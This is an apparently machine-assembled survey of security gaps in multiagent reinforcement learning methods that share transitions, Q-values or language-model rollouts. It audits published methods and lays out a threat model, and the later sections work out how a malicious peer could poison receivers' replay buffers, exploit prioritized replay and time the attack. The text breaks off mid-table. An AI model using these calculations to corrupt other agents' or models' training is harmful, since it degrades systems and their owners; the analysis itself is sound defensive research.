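# Security of shared experience and shared Q-values in multiagent reinforcement learning: poisoning, inference and missing defences

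## How learning agents share transitions and Q-values

Multiagent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program that acts, observes the result and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. It might control a simulated robot, a traffic light or a character in a grid-world game. Learning this way takes many attempts, and usually more when several agents learn at once, because each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn. Since the early 1990s, researchers have therefore let agents share either records of their experience or their estimates of how good each action is. Since 2025, groups of language models have pooled training data in much the same way. Most of these methods assume that peers are honest, but a peer that sends false data can mislead every agent that trains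 on that data.

### How an agent learns a Q-value

At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action, receives a reward (a number, possibly zero or negative) and reaches a new state. A transition records the state, action, reward and next state for one step. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1 now.

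Q-learning, the algorithm underneath most of the sharing methods, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. This estimate is the Q-value. After every transition the agent corrects it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the gap between the current Q-value and the value implied by the reward and the next state. The learning rate η, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the agent closes in each update.

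Suppose a robot in a corridor has a Q-value of 2 for moving right. It moves right, receives a reward of 1, and arrives in a cell where its best action has a Q-value of 5. With γ = 0.9, the transition implies a value of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the TD error is 3.5. A learning rate of 0.1 then raises the Q-value from 2 to 2.35.

Only 1 of that 5.5 came from the environment. The other 4.5 came from the estimate for the next cell in the robot's own table. Learning from one's own estimates is called bootstrapping. It explains much of why sharing works, because a correct Q-value placed in one cell spreads backwards, update by update, to the cells that lead there, though a wrong Q-value spreads in the same way.

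The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but it sometimes takes a random one to explore. The Q-values fit in a table when the problem is small, but a neural network estimates them when it is large. The standard algorithm that uses a neural network this way is the deep Q-network (DQN).

The usual model for several agents is the Markov game. Each agent picks an action, the combined actions determine the probability of each possible next state, and each agent receives its own reward, which can depend on every agent's action. In a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. For a single learner the game is unstable, since an action that worked before may fail later only because a teammate has changed its behaviour.

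The question of what agents in such a game should tell each other goes back to experiments that Ming Tan published in 1993, according to Nunes and Oliveira's *On Learning by Exchanging Advice*. Tan's agents hunted prey and shared what they sensed, whole episodes of play, or the policies they had learned. Sharing episodes or policies sped up learning but required communication. Nunes and Oliveira argue that sharing has a limit, because agents that share everything amount to a single learner and may all follow the same path through the problem. In their own traffic-light simulation, advice from better-scoring peers could speed learning, but bad advice or blind reliance on advice could disturb it, even though no agent was trying to do harm.

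### The replay buffer

DQN keeps transitions in a replay buffer and draws its training samples from there, rather than using each transition once and discarding it. This breaks up the correlation between consecutive steps and lets the learner learn from a rare event more than once. In the baseline for Atari games in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015), the buffer held the last million transitions. The learner drew 32 of them at random for every four new ones, so it used each transition eight times on average.

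Schaul and colleagues replaced the uniform draw with one that favours surprising transitions. Their rule gives transition i the sampling probability

P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α

where the priority p_i is the size of the transition's TD error when the agent last trained on it, plus a small constant so that nothing drops to zero. The exponent α controls how strongly priority matters. At α = 0 every transition has the same chance; in the Atari experiments 0.6 worked best for this version of the rule. Take a buffer of three transitions with priorities 4, 1 and 1. At α = 0.6 the first has a 53% chance of selection and the others 23% each, where a uniform draw would give each a third. A new transition has no TD error yet, so it enters at the highest priority then in the buffer.

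Oversampling distorts what the agent learns, because surprising events now look more common than they are. The remedy is an importance-sampling weight,

w_i = (1/N · 1/P(i))^β

where N is the number of transitions in the buffer. The learner divides all the weights by the largest one and multiplies each TD error by its transition's weight before updating. At β = 1 the correction is complete: in the example, the surprising transition would have a weight of 0.44 and the other two a weight of 1, which exactly offsets its higher chance of selection. Schaul and colleagues started β at 0.4 and raised it to 1 over the course of training, on the reasoning that bias matters most near the end, so early in training the surprising transitions keep part of their extra pull.

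DQN with prioritized replay beat DQN with uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games. However, the size of a transition's TD error only approximates how useful the transition is for learning. Schaul and colleagues noted that it can be a poor guide when rewards are noisy. They also proposed a variant that uses the rank of a transition's error instead of its size, which makes the variant insensitive to outliers.

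### Relaying transitions

Q-learning can learn from behaviour other than the agent's own, so an agent can train on a transition that happened to somebody else. All it has to do is put the transition in its buffer. Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2024), in *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this called SUPER, short for Selective Multi-Agent Prioritized Experience Relay. Each round of training has three steps:

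1. Every agent collects a batch of transitions and stores them in its own replay buffer.
2. Every agent picks out its transitions with the largest TD errors and sends them to all the others, which insert them directly into their buffers.
3. Every agent draws a training sample from its own buffer and updates its Q-network.

The first and third steps are ordinary DQN. In the second, under the simplest selection rule, an agent keeps a list of its last 1,500 TD errors and sends a new transition if that transition's error falls within the top fraction of the list, say the top tenth. This fraction is called the bandwidth. Another version estimates the cut-off from the mean and variance of recent errors, and a third sends each transition with a probability proportional to its error. So that agents can learn from each other's transitions, SUPER also requires an "anonymous" game, in which all agents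 have the same possible observations and actions and the environment reacts to each of them identically.

Even at a low bandwidth, much of an agent's buffer can come from its peers. In Pursuit, one of the test games, eight pursuers learn to surround evaders on a grid. At a bandwidth of 0.1, each pursuer receives about 0.7 transitions from its seven peers for every one of its own, so roughly 41% of the transitions entering its buffer come from them. At 0.01, the share is under 7%.

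Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared SUPER with the same DQN variant learning without any sharing. Besides Pursuit, the games included Battle, where two teams of six fight, and Adversarial-Pursuit, where eight prey evade four predators and can at best score zero. Only one team shared in the last two games. The figures are total team rewards for the top-fraction rule at a bandwidth of 0.1:

| Game | Training steps | No sharing | SUPER |
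|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | 800,000 | 181.4 | 454.5 |
| Battle | 150,000 | −19.0 | 5.5 |
| Adversarial-Pursuit | 300,000 | −719.8 | −506.3 |

The Battle result was measured mid-training. By 300,000 steps the gap had narrowed to 17.05 against 9.46, so part of the benefit of sharing in Battle was faster learning. SUPER also did better than two established multiagent algorithms. It lost only to a fully centralised scheme in which all agents use one set of network parameters, and only in Adversarial-Pursuit.

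The benefit of sharing depended mainly on which transitions agents sent. In Pursuit and Battle, agents that shared everything, or a small random selection, did not do significantly better than agents that shared nothing. In Pursuit the best results came at bandwidths between 0.01 and 0.1. *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Souza, Ramos and Ralha, 2019) had reported a similar result with two DQN agents, each learning to balance a pole on a cart. After every episode an agent posted a request on a public board, and the other sent it a batch of up to 128 transitions. Random batches did not help. When the request included a map of the states that the agent had rarely visited, and the batch came from those states, the agents needed 51% fewer episodes to master the task.

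In Souza and colleagues' best variant, the receiver specifies what it lacks, whereas in SUPER the sender judges what is useful by measuring surprise against its own Q-values and assuming that the receiver would be surprised too. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call this only a heuristic and do not expect it to work when the agents' situations are very different. They suggest that future versions might use the receiver's TD error instead. Step 2 does not require the receiver to check that a transition is useful before it is stored.

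### Asking for Q-values

In the other form of sharing, agents pass on what they have learned instead of the raw experience. An agent in an unfamiliar state asks its peers what they know about it. The agent that asks is the advisee, and any agent that answers is an advisor. *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (da Silva, Glatt and Costa, 2017) introduced these terms because "teacher" suggests an expert whose behaviour no longer changes. In its framework, all agents are still learning, and any agent can take either role at any step.

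Their best-performing method, AdhocTD, advises on actions, but later Q-value methods took over much of its protocol. At each step the advisee computes a probability of asking,

P_ask(s) = (1 + v_a)^(−√n(s))

where n(s) is the number of times it has visited state s and v_a is a constant, 0.5 in the experiments. In a state it has never seen, the advisee always asks. After four visits the probability is 44%, after 25 it is 13%, and after 100 it is below 2%. If it asks, it broadcasts a request to every agent within reach. An agent that receives the request answers with probability

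P_give(s) = 1 − (1 + v_g)^(−√n(s) · [max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)])

where n(s) and the Q-values are now the advisor's own, and v_g was 1.5. The bracket measures how much the choice of action matters. An advisor with 25 visits answers about 90% of the time if its best and worst actions differ by 0.5, and about 20% of the time if they differ by 0.05. When several answers arrive, the advisee takes a majority vote and performs the winning action.

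Messages use bandwidth and battery power, so AdhocTD limits them with two budgets, one for receiving advice and one for giving it. Da Silva and colleagues set both at 1,000 and tested the method in simulated robot soccer, with three learning attackers against a skilled goalkeeper. From episode 1,400 until training ended at episode 5,000, agents using AdhocTD scored significantly more often than agents learning without advice, and they used less than 40% of their budget. Agents that instead shared the transitions of successful episodes used up the same budget within 80 episodes and gained only a brief improvement.

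Zhu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *A Q-values Sharing Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning under Budget Constraint*, replaced the advised action with a Q-value. Their method, PSAF (partaker-sharer advising framework), keeps AdhocTD's asking rule and both budgets. The request is more detailed, however: along with its state, the advisee broadcasts how many times it has updated its Q-value for each action there. A potential advisor looks up its own best action in that state and answers only if

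m_advisor × ξ > m_advisee

where each m counts that agent's updates for the action in question. The factor ξ is d/(d + 1), with d the difference between the advisor's highest and lowest Q-values in the state. Suppose the advisor has made 30 updates and the advisee four. If d is 1, then ξ is 0.5, the left side comes to 15, and the advisor answers. If d is only 0.1, the left side is 2.7 and the advisor stays silent. An answer consists of the action, its Q-value and the advisor's scaled count, which serves as a measure of confidence.

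The advisee may now hold several Q-values for the same action. PSAF keeps one, chosen either at random (as in the experiments) or by the highest confidence, a number the advisor itself supplied. The advisee replaces its own Q-value with this one, then performs the action with the highest Q-value in its updated table. Zhu and colleagues report that PSAF learned faster than AdhocTD in a predator-prey game, robot soccer and a third cooperative game, with both limited and unlimited budgets.

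An advisee can average a received Q-value with its own, take a weighted mix of the two or, most bluntly, replace its own value. If the advisee's value is 2 and the advisor sends 6, averaging gives 4, a weighted mix with a quarter of the weight on the advice gives 3, and replacement gives 6. Averaging treats all agents as equally informed, so outdated values make good ones worse. Weighting can favour the more experienced agent, but Zhu and colleagues argue that an advisee that knows almost nothing about a state only makes the result worse by mixing in its own value. Their asking and answering rules are meant to limit replacement to states where the advisor knows much more. This argument is reasonable as long as the counts are accurate.

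An advised action directly affects one step. The advisee performs it, receives a real reward from the environment, and updates its Q-value. Action advice also works between agents that run different learning algorithms. An advised Q-value goes into the advisee's table, where it guides every later visit to the state and, through bootstrapping, affects the estimates for earlier states. Zhu and colleagues see this as the advantage of Q-value advice, because an advisee that only follows an action must still learn the action's value while its teammates keep changing. However, Q-value advice requires the advisor and advisee to have similar reward functions, and its mistakes last longer. If a received Q-value is wrong and the advisee learns at a rate of 0.1, about 35% of the error remains after ten updates, even when the rest of the table is accurate.

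In *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), the advisee receives the Q-values of all the actions in a state and uses them to adjust its probability of choosing each action, instead of overwriting its Q-table. Asking and answering share one budget, and both become less likely as it runs down. An advisor that has visited the state less often than the advisee may not answer at all. The advisee can also use advice from a slightly different state, such as one with an obstacle in one extra cell, which makes useful advice easier to find.

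Advice can do damage even when it is honest. In *Cautiously-Optimistic Knowledge Sharing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ba, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a game in which miners can pick up stones for a small immediate reward or stand at a gold mine for several steps, losing a point at each step, to get a much larger reward. Under AdhocTD, the experienced agents' preference for stones spread through the whole team. In their alternative, CONS, advisors report both their best and their worst action, and the advisee shifts its action probabilities only part of the way towards the advice. CONS agents found the gold more reliably and used about a third as much of the asking budget as AdhocTD agents, and 8% as much in a second game about cleaning a river. CONS makes bad advice less harmful, but it still weights each advisor by a figure that the advisor reports about itself.

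These exchanges are open to poisoning and inference attacks. In poisoning, a participant shares false transitions or Q-values so that agents training on them learn the wrong behaviour. In an inference attack, a participant uses the data another agent shares, or how it answers queries, to work out private information such as where that agent has been or what earns it reward.

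## What published sharing methods assume about their peers

Few of the methods described so far give the receiving agent a way to reject a false message. Hossain, La and colleagues (2023) argue in *BRNES* that this is true of the field in general. They write that attempts to use experience sharing in decentralised systems have "relied on trusted environments" and overlooked both manipulation by advisors and inference by advisees. BRNES is their own defence for agents that share Q-values, so they had a reason to describe the gap as wide. An audit of the methods mostly supports their claim, which also holds for methods published since.

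### An audit of eleven methods

In Q-RTS (Matta et al., 2019), a central aggregator collects Q-values from all agents and, according to Hossain and colleagues, builds a "swarm matrix" from the extremes. SEAC (2020) trains actor-critic agents, which learn a policy directly, along with an estimate of its value. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the agents share all their experience, and each uses importance sampling to account for its peers' different policies.

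Dahal and Vaezi (2025), in *Selective Experience Sharing in Reinforcement Learning Enhances Interference Management*, apply SMART, a method much like SUPER, to mobile networks. Each base station runs a DQN agent that sets the power and beam direction for its users. When interference from a neighbouring cell exceeds a threshold, the station sends the transition to the other stations, which add it to their replay buffers. In a simulation, the stations shared about a quarter of their transitions and still reached 98% of the spectral efficiency (data carried per unit of bandwidth) of stations that shared everything.

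The three newest sharing methods train language models. The shared item is now a rollout, which is a model's complete answer to a prompt. A program called a verifier scores each rollout, for instance by checking whether it contains the correct number. The model answers each prompt several times and learns from each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward.

- SAPO, from Amico, Passamani Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, runs on a swarm of separate computers, or nodes. Each node trains its own model and broadcasts questions, answer keys and rollouts to the rest.
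- HACPO, from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, shares rollouts among models of different sizes or families that serve the same kind of task.
- Mutual RL, from Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, offers three levels of sharing inside one training system. A learner can train on its peers' rollouts, use only their rewards when it computes its own advantages, or take over a peer's correct answer to a prompt that it failed itself.

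The last entry in the table, *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025), is a Q-learning experiment in which a student takes advice from several teachers and some of the advice is deliberately bad.

| Method | What agents exchange | Who supplies it | What the receiver checks | Models a dishonest peer? | Tests an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdhocTD (2017) | Recommended actions | Any agent in reach that rates itself experienced | Majority vote over the answers | No | No |
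| Q-RTS (2019) | Q-values | All agents, through a central aggregator | Nothing; it weights the values | No | No |
| SEAC (2020) | All transitions | All agents | Nothing; it corrects for differences in policy | No | No |
| PSAF (2020) | A Q-value and a confidence count | Any agent whose own count is high enough | Nothing; it picks at random or by the stated confidence | No | No |
| Differential advising (2020) | Q-values for every action in a state | Neighbouring agents | Nothing | No | No |
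| SUPER (2024) | Transitions with large TD errors | All agents on a team | Nothing | No | No |
| SMART (2025) | Transitions recorded under strong interference | Other base stations | Nothing | No | No |
| SAPO (2025) | Questions, answer keys and rollouts | Any node in the swarm | Scores rollouts locally, using the sender's answer key | No | Not in the controlled experiments |
| HACPO (2026) | Rollouts and rewards | Models trained together | Applies a shared reward function and weights peers by average reward | No | No |
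| Mutual RL (2026) | Rollouts, rewards or correct answers | Models in one training system | At the strictest level, accepts only answers that a verifier passed | No | No |
| Multi-teacher Q-learning (2025) | Recommended actions | Several teachers | Chooses a teacher by past reward or by similarity of goal | Partly | Yes, by varying how often advice is bad |

SMART has the same gap as SUPER, since the receiver stores whatever experience it is sent. SUPER's test games include opponents, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained the opposing team in Battle beforehand and did not let it share experience with the learning agents. Battle therefore doesn't test what happens when an enemy adds data to the replay buffer.

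When a receiver tests what its peers send, it usually tests for relevance or skill. SEAC's correction depends on how likely each policy was to take an action, so it can't detect a false reward in a shared transition. AdhocTD's majority vote would reject a single malicious advisor's action if two honest advisors agreed on another, but if only one agent answers, the receiver follows its advice. Q-RTS looks even more vulnerable, because a matrix built from extreme values will tend to keep an inflated value and discard the honest ones.

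The language-model methods come closer to checking what peers send, because a program can often establish whether an answer is correct. The value of that check depends on who runs the program and what data it uses. A SAPO node scores incoming rollouts itself and can filter them by any rule, but the same message supplies the answers, the answer key and the data that specify how to verify them. In Mutual RL, each model's own workers score its rollouts before publishing them, so a learner that accepts only "verified" successes is relying on the sender's score. That is harmless inside one training system, but between strangers it would mean trusting a score that the learner hasn't checked.

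HACPO applies the same reward function to every rollout and weights each peer's contribution to a learner by the ratio of the peer's average reward to the learner's. A peer that averages 0.6 gets a weight of 2 when the learner averages 0.3. Because the averages cover a whole batch of prompts, a peer that answered nearly all of them well and misled on a few chosen ones would lose very little weight.

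Zhang and colleagues had good reason to use the weighting even with honest peers. When they tried simple sharing, without the weighting or HACPO's other corrections, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 0.635 to 0.583. The same model reached 0.684 training alone with the same base algorithm and 0.755 with HACPO. Amico and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. Nodes that drew four of their eight training samples per round from the swarm collected 94% more reward than nodes that shared nothing. With six of the eight from the swarm, the gain shrank to 68% and performance fluctuated, which they attribute partly to weaker peers' answers making stronger models worse. If honest data can reduce performance, the absence of any test with dishonest data is a serious omission.

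The multi-teacher study comes closest to filling this gap. Each teacher recommends its best action with a set probability and otherwise the action it rates worst, so wrong advice is always harmful. This is a fair model of an unreliable teacher, but an adversary would choose when to lie, presumably in the states where lying would harm the student most.

### How far the trusted-environment claim holds

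Hossain and colleagues support their claim with a table comparing BRNES with seven earlier frameworks. According to the table, four of these (AdhocTD, Q-RTS, PSAF and differential advising) address neither false advice nor privacy attacks. Ye and colleagues independently support the claim for advising methods. They note that earlier methods considered only benign and cooperative agents, except for a 2020 paper by largely the same group, which introduced malicious agents that give false advice.

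The exception also appears in Hossain and colleagues' own table, with ticks for false advice and decentralised learning. Taken literally, the table contradicts the claim. They answer that the 2020 paper solved the problem only partially, since its defence would fail against an attacker who plans around it. That objection applies to the defence and doesn't change the fact that the paper had dropped the assumption of trust three years earlier.

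Two other frameworks, both from 2021, have ticks. Figura and colleagues' study of consensus learning, in which agents repeatedly combine their estimates with their neighbours', has one in each column, and Li and colleagues' method has one for privacy. Hossain and colleagues set both aside as centralised. That label is debatable for the consensus learning study, because consensus methods are generally meant to let agents agree without a central server.

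Only a narrower claim holds for the frameworks in the table, namely that none of the earlier ones combined decentralised advising with protection against both false advice and inference. The broad claim holds, with little qualification, for the methods that relay transitions, which the table leaves out.

Behzadan and Munir (2018) had already listed the experience memory (the replay buffer) among the parts of an agent that an attacker could target, in *The Faults in Our π\*s*, a survey of security in deep reinforcement learning. They distinguished injection, which inserts extra transitions to change the mix that the agent learns from, from modification, which alters transitions already recorded. They explained that both are hard to detect because a reinforcement learner's data shift anyway as it explores, whereas a supervised learner trains on data from a fixed distribution, so a shift is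 a warning sign.

However, they considered attackers who break into the memory through a physical or software flaw, or who manipulate the environment so that the agent itself records misleading transitions. They did not consider a peer with permission to write to the buffer. They sorted the published attacks by whether the attacker altered the observation, the state or the reward. The attack closest to tampering with stored experience, by Han and colleagues, flipped the sign of selected rewards in a training batch, affecting at most 5% of the experiences. This slowed learning, but the agent still learned the best actions given enough time.

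Later overviews used similar categories. Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) organised their survey of security and privacy by state, action, environment and reward, though they note that reinforcement learning may require data sharing and that an attacker could target the network links that carry it. A thesis on transfer between agents, *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), compares experience-sharing methods by properties such as the source of the experience and the rule for selecting it, but its comparison table has no column for security.

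### Attacks from the environment's side

Most research on attacking multiagent learning studies routes other than sharing between agents. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2023) place the attacker between the agents and the environment, where it can change actions before they reach the environment and rewards before they reach the agents. The attacker tries to make every agent follow a policy it has chosen, while keeping the number of altered actions plus the total size of the reward changes small. Liu and Lai count the attack as successful if the share of steps on which agents depart from that policy approaches zero over time.

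Liu and Lai show that in some games an attacker that changes only actions or only rewards cannot succeed efficiently, even if it knows the environment completely. An attacker that changes both can succeed without prior knowledge of the environment or the agents' algorithms, provided it has a target policy and the agents are competent learners. The share of steps it interferes with approaches zero as training continues.

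Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) point out in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an outsider often cannot change an agent's rewards. Their attacker controls the victim's peer during training and changes only how the peer behaves. In their simplest example, the victim earns 1 for matching the peer's action, r for doing nothing and 0 for a mismatch, and the attacker wants it to do nothing. The attacker's best option is to make the peer choose between its two actions at random, so that matching earns 0.5 on average. If r is 0.3, no behaviour by the peer will work, whereas an attacker with access to the rewards could raise r above 1. In general, deciding whether such an attack is possible is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently for every large game.

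Neither attack uses a sharing channel, but sharing gives a peer some of the direct control over rewards that Mohammadi and colleagues considered impractical. A peer that relays a transition includes the reward as a number in the message, and in SUPER or SMART the receiver trains on it. This control is partial because the victim's own transitions still contain true rewards, but peers can supply a large part of a buffer, as they did in SUPER's Pursuit game.

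Mohammadi and colleagues mention that if the victim trains offline, on data collected beforehand, the attacker could poison those data directly. Their review of earlier work also includes one attack on whole observation-action-reward records in single-agent learning. These ideas could have been used to design an attack on shared experience, but their paper addresses a different question.

### When trusting peers is reasonable

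Most of these methods were designed for settings where one owner runs every agent on machines it controls, so it would be unfair to call them insecure by design. Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied whether selective sharing speeds up learning, and they trained all the sharing agents themselves in simulated games. In Mutual RL, one system allocates the hardware, runs the models and records where each piece of experience came from. Zhang and colleagues have in mind a company that uses a small model for quick replies and a large one for hard problems. In such settings, a malicious peer would mean that somebody had already broken in, and the intruder would probably have easier ways to do damage. Checks would also use computation and discard some useful data.

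Trusting peers is harder to justify when the agents have different owners. In SMART, that trust is reasonable if one operator runs all the base stations. But a competitor that owned a neighbouring station could gain by sending transitions that taught its rival to transmit at low power. Each SMART transition it received would also reveal the coordinates of a phone user in the sender's cell.

Besides their controlled experiments with SAPO, Amico and colleagues have already run an open demonstration in which volunteers contributed thousands of nodes, using their own hardware and models. A node does not have to train, and they note that a human could supply its answers, since other nodes receive only text. They designed the swarm this way to make it easy to join, but as a result a receiving node has very little information about how a rollout was produced.

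Common ownership also protects agents less than it seems to when outsiders can physically reach them. A company may own every robot in a warehouse or every car in a fleet, but a thief who takes one robot and alters its software then controls a trusted peer.

### The threat model

Four kinds of adversary cover these cases. "Advisor" here includes any agent that sends transitions or rollouts, whether or not somebody asked for them.

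| Adversary | Where it sits | What it knows | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious advisor | A participant that supplies Q-values, actions, transitions or rollouts | The task's states, actions and rewards, and the state the advisee is asking about | To slow the advisee's learning or steer it towards a chosen behaviour, without detection |
| Curious advisee | A participant that requests or receives experience | The task's states, actions and rewards, but not the advisor's current state | To work out where the advisor is, what earns it reward and what it will do next |
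| Compromised channel | On the link between two honest agents | Whatever passes over the link in readable form | To read messages, or to alter, replay or block them |
| Compromised software | Inside an honest agent's own system | Potentially everything, including the replay buffer and the learning algorithm | To copy stored experience or to rewrite it |

The malicious advisor and curious advisee come from Hossain and colleagues, who assume that both adversaries know the reward function and the location of the goal. This favours the attacker, although an agent that has learned the same task would know much of it anyway. The curious advisee follows the protocol and asks about every state and action in turn until it has reconstructed the advisor's Q-table. The compromised channel extends Lei and colleagues' remark about network links. The compromised software is based on Behzadan and Munir,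 who describe an intruder with access to the replay memory during training or between sessions.

These threats need different defences. Encryption and digital signatures protect messages against an attacker on the link, but not against a malicious advisor, which holds a valid key and signs its own false data, or a curious advisee, which is the intended recipient. An intruder in the receiver's software can change a transition after it has passed every check on incoming messages.

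In AdhocTD and its successors, every agent may ask for advice and give it, so one participant can be both a malicious advisor and a curious advisee. It could use the answers it receives to choose what false advice to give. Adversaries can also collude. Three colluding advisors out of five control a majority vote, and in an open swarm a single person might run all three.

An attacker who manipulates only the environment falls outside the four categories, but the attack can still affect what agents share. If someone deceives one robot's sensors, the robot records false transitions and shares them as ordinary experience. Under SUPER's selection rule, it sends those with the largest temporal-difference errors.

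## False transitions sent into other agents' replay buffers

In SUPER, a method in which agents send each other their most surprising transitions, a malicious agent can corrupt its peers' training by sending made-up transitions, without breaking into anything. The pseudocode that Gerstgrasser and colleagues published inserts the sender's selected transitions directly into every other agent's replay buffer, with no step where the receiver can reject them.

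Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this attack, even in 2025 or 2026. Estimates of the damage therefore come from calculations based on the published algorithms and from experiments with related attacks.

### From message to policy

For example, a robot learning to cross a warehouse laid out as a grid may have rarely visited a certain aisle, so its Q-values there are close to zero. A peer sends it a false transition in which entering the aisle earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. Nothing changes until the learner draws this transition from its replay buffer. At a learning rate of 0.1, the update then moves the Q-value for entering the aisle a tenth of the way from 0 to the claimed 10, raising it to 1. After ten draws, the Q-value is about 6.5.

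The robot's own experience then spreads the error. Whenever the robot trains on a true transition that leads to the aisle's entrance, the update's target includes the inflated Q-value. If the false value settles at 10 and γ is 0.9, the best action appears to be worth 9 one cell earlier, 8.1 two cells earlier, and 3.5 ten cells earlier. Deleting the false transition later would not repair the table, because the robot learned these earlier cells' values from true transitions. It would have to relearn them from uncorrupted data. In a DQN, each update also shifts the estimates for states that resemble the aisle.

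A false reward partly corrects itself, because the agent tries the rewarded action and records the real result. A false penalty lasts longer, because the agent avoids the penalised action and so gathers little evidence against it. In SUPER's experiments with Pursuit, the share of random actions fell to 1 in 1,000 by the end of exploration. With five actions to choose from, an agent at that stage would try a given avoided action about once in 5,000 visits to the state. False penalties spread less easily than false rewards, though, because the Q-learning target uses only the best action in the next state. A false penalty therefore affects earlier states only if it hits the action that was best, and it lowers their targets only as far as the second-best action allows.

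The reward in a false transition can be correct. Suppose the best Q-value in the cell beside the goal is 9 and the discount factor is 0.9. A false transition in which the robot moves from the far side of the warehouse to that cell in one step, with a reward of 0, has a target of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Both cells exist and the reward is ordinary, but the robot learns to overestimate a useless action.

### How much of the data one peer supplies

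If ten agents each share a tenth of their transitions, a receiver gets 0.1 transitions from each of its nine peers for every one it collects itself, for a total of 1.9. One peer therefore supplies 0.1/1.9, or about 5%, of the receiver's new data. The other rows below come from the same calculation, which assumes that all agents collect experience at the same speed. They are not experimental results.

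| Malicious behaviour in a group of ten | Share of a receiver's new data |
|---|---|
| One peer keeps to a bandwidth of 0.01 | 0.9% |
| One peer keeps to a bandwidth of 0.1 | 5.3% |
| Three peers keep to a bandwidth of 0.1 | 16% |
| One peer sends a false transition at every step | 36% |
| One peer sends ten false transitions at every step | 85% |

The last two rows are possible because the bandwidth is a setting in the sender's own program. A receiver could easily count what each peer sends and drop the excess, but the published algorithm doesn't do this. The attacker also needs only one broadcast to reach all nine buffers. In Pursuit, where eight agents shared at a bandwidth of 0.1 and a buffer held 120,000 transitions, a false transition would stay in the buffer for about 70,000 of the receiver's own steps, or roughly 140 full-length episodes.

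The sender alone decides what is relevant, so a dishonest agent can send any transition, including ones from states that the victim has barely explored. Gerstgrasser and colleagues propose that future versions select transitions by the receiver's TD error instead. This could make honest sharing more useful, but it would also favour false transitions, because a transition that contradicts what the receiver has learned produces a large TD error.

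### What prioritized replay adds

The 5% is a share of what enters the buffer. Prioritized replay can raise the share that the learner actually trains on. Suppose a buffer contains 10,000 honest transitions with a TD error of 0.1 and ten false ones with a TD error of 5. The sampling formula then gives these shares, again by calculation:

| Sampling rule | Share of samples that are false |
|---|---|
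| Uniform | 0.1% |
| Proportional to error, α = 0.6 | 1.0% |
| Proportional to error, α = 0.6, errors clipped at 1 | 0.4% |
| Proportional to error, α = 1 | 4.8% |
| By rank of error, α = 0.7 | 7.9% |

SUPER's experiments used an α of 0.6. The third row reflects a common practice in DQN implementations. Schaul and colleagues, for example, clipped rewards and TD errors to between −1 and 1 for stability in their Atari experiments.

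The 7.9% share in the last row is surprisingly high for a rule meant to resist outliers. The rank-based rule does stop an attacker from gaining by exaggerating errors. If the ten false transitions had errors of 500 instead of 5, they would take 14% of samples under the proportional rule at α = 0.6 without clipping, but still 7.9% under the rank-based rule. But the top ten ranks get that 7.9% no matter how small their lead is, so the false transitions only need slightly larger errors than the honest ones. Real buffers also contain honest transitions with large errors, which would reduce all these shares.

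Importance-sampling weights offset the extra sampling. At α = 0.6, the learner draws each false transition in the example about 10.5 times as often as an honest one. Full correction (β = 1) multiplies the false transition's TD error by 1/10.5, so its average effect is the same as under uniform sampling. At the starting β of 0.4, the multiplier is 0.39, so false transitions have about four times the influence they would have under uniform sampling, which makes early training the best time to attack. Even with full correction, false transitions produce larger updates because their TD errors are larger. In the example, the ten false transitions make up 0.1% of the buffer but nearly 5% of the total size of all updates, unless the learner clips errors.

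These figures describe one moment. The later effect depends on whether the buffer also contains honest data about the same action. Suppose it holds nine honest transitions that imply a value of 1 and a false one that implies 6. Under uniform sampling, the Q-value settles at the average, 1.5. The false transition then has an error of 4.5, which further training can't remove because moving the Q-value towards 6 would increase the error on the other nine. Most honest transitions lose priority as the agent learns to predict them, but the false one keeps its priority. At α = 0.6, prioritized sampling would hold the Q-value at about 2.0 without correction and about 1.8 with β = 0.4. Only β = 1 returns it to 1.5.

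If the receiver has no honest data about the action, the Q-value moves to the false value. The false transition then produces no error and its priority falls, so it looks like one the agent has learned correctly.

Schaul and colleagues discuss a related problem, unlearnable transitions, caused by random rewards rather than by attackers. They considered prioritizing a transition by how much its error has changed since the last replay, so that contradictory data would lose its priority. This did no better than the ordinary rule in their preliminary experiments, but they mostly used environments with little randomness and no false data, so the result is weak evidence about its value as a defence.

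### Poisoning a dataset that several learners share

Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker that changes the rewards in a fixed dataset before several agents learn from it. Their smallest example has two learners, one step and two actions each. In each cell, the first number is learner 1's reward and the second is learner 2's:

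| | Learner 2 plays A | Learner 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 plays A | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
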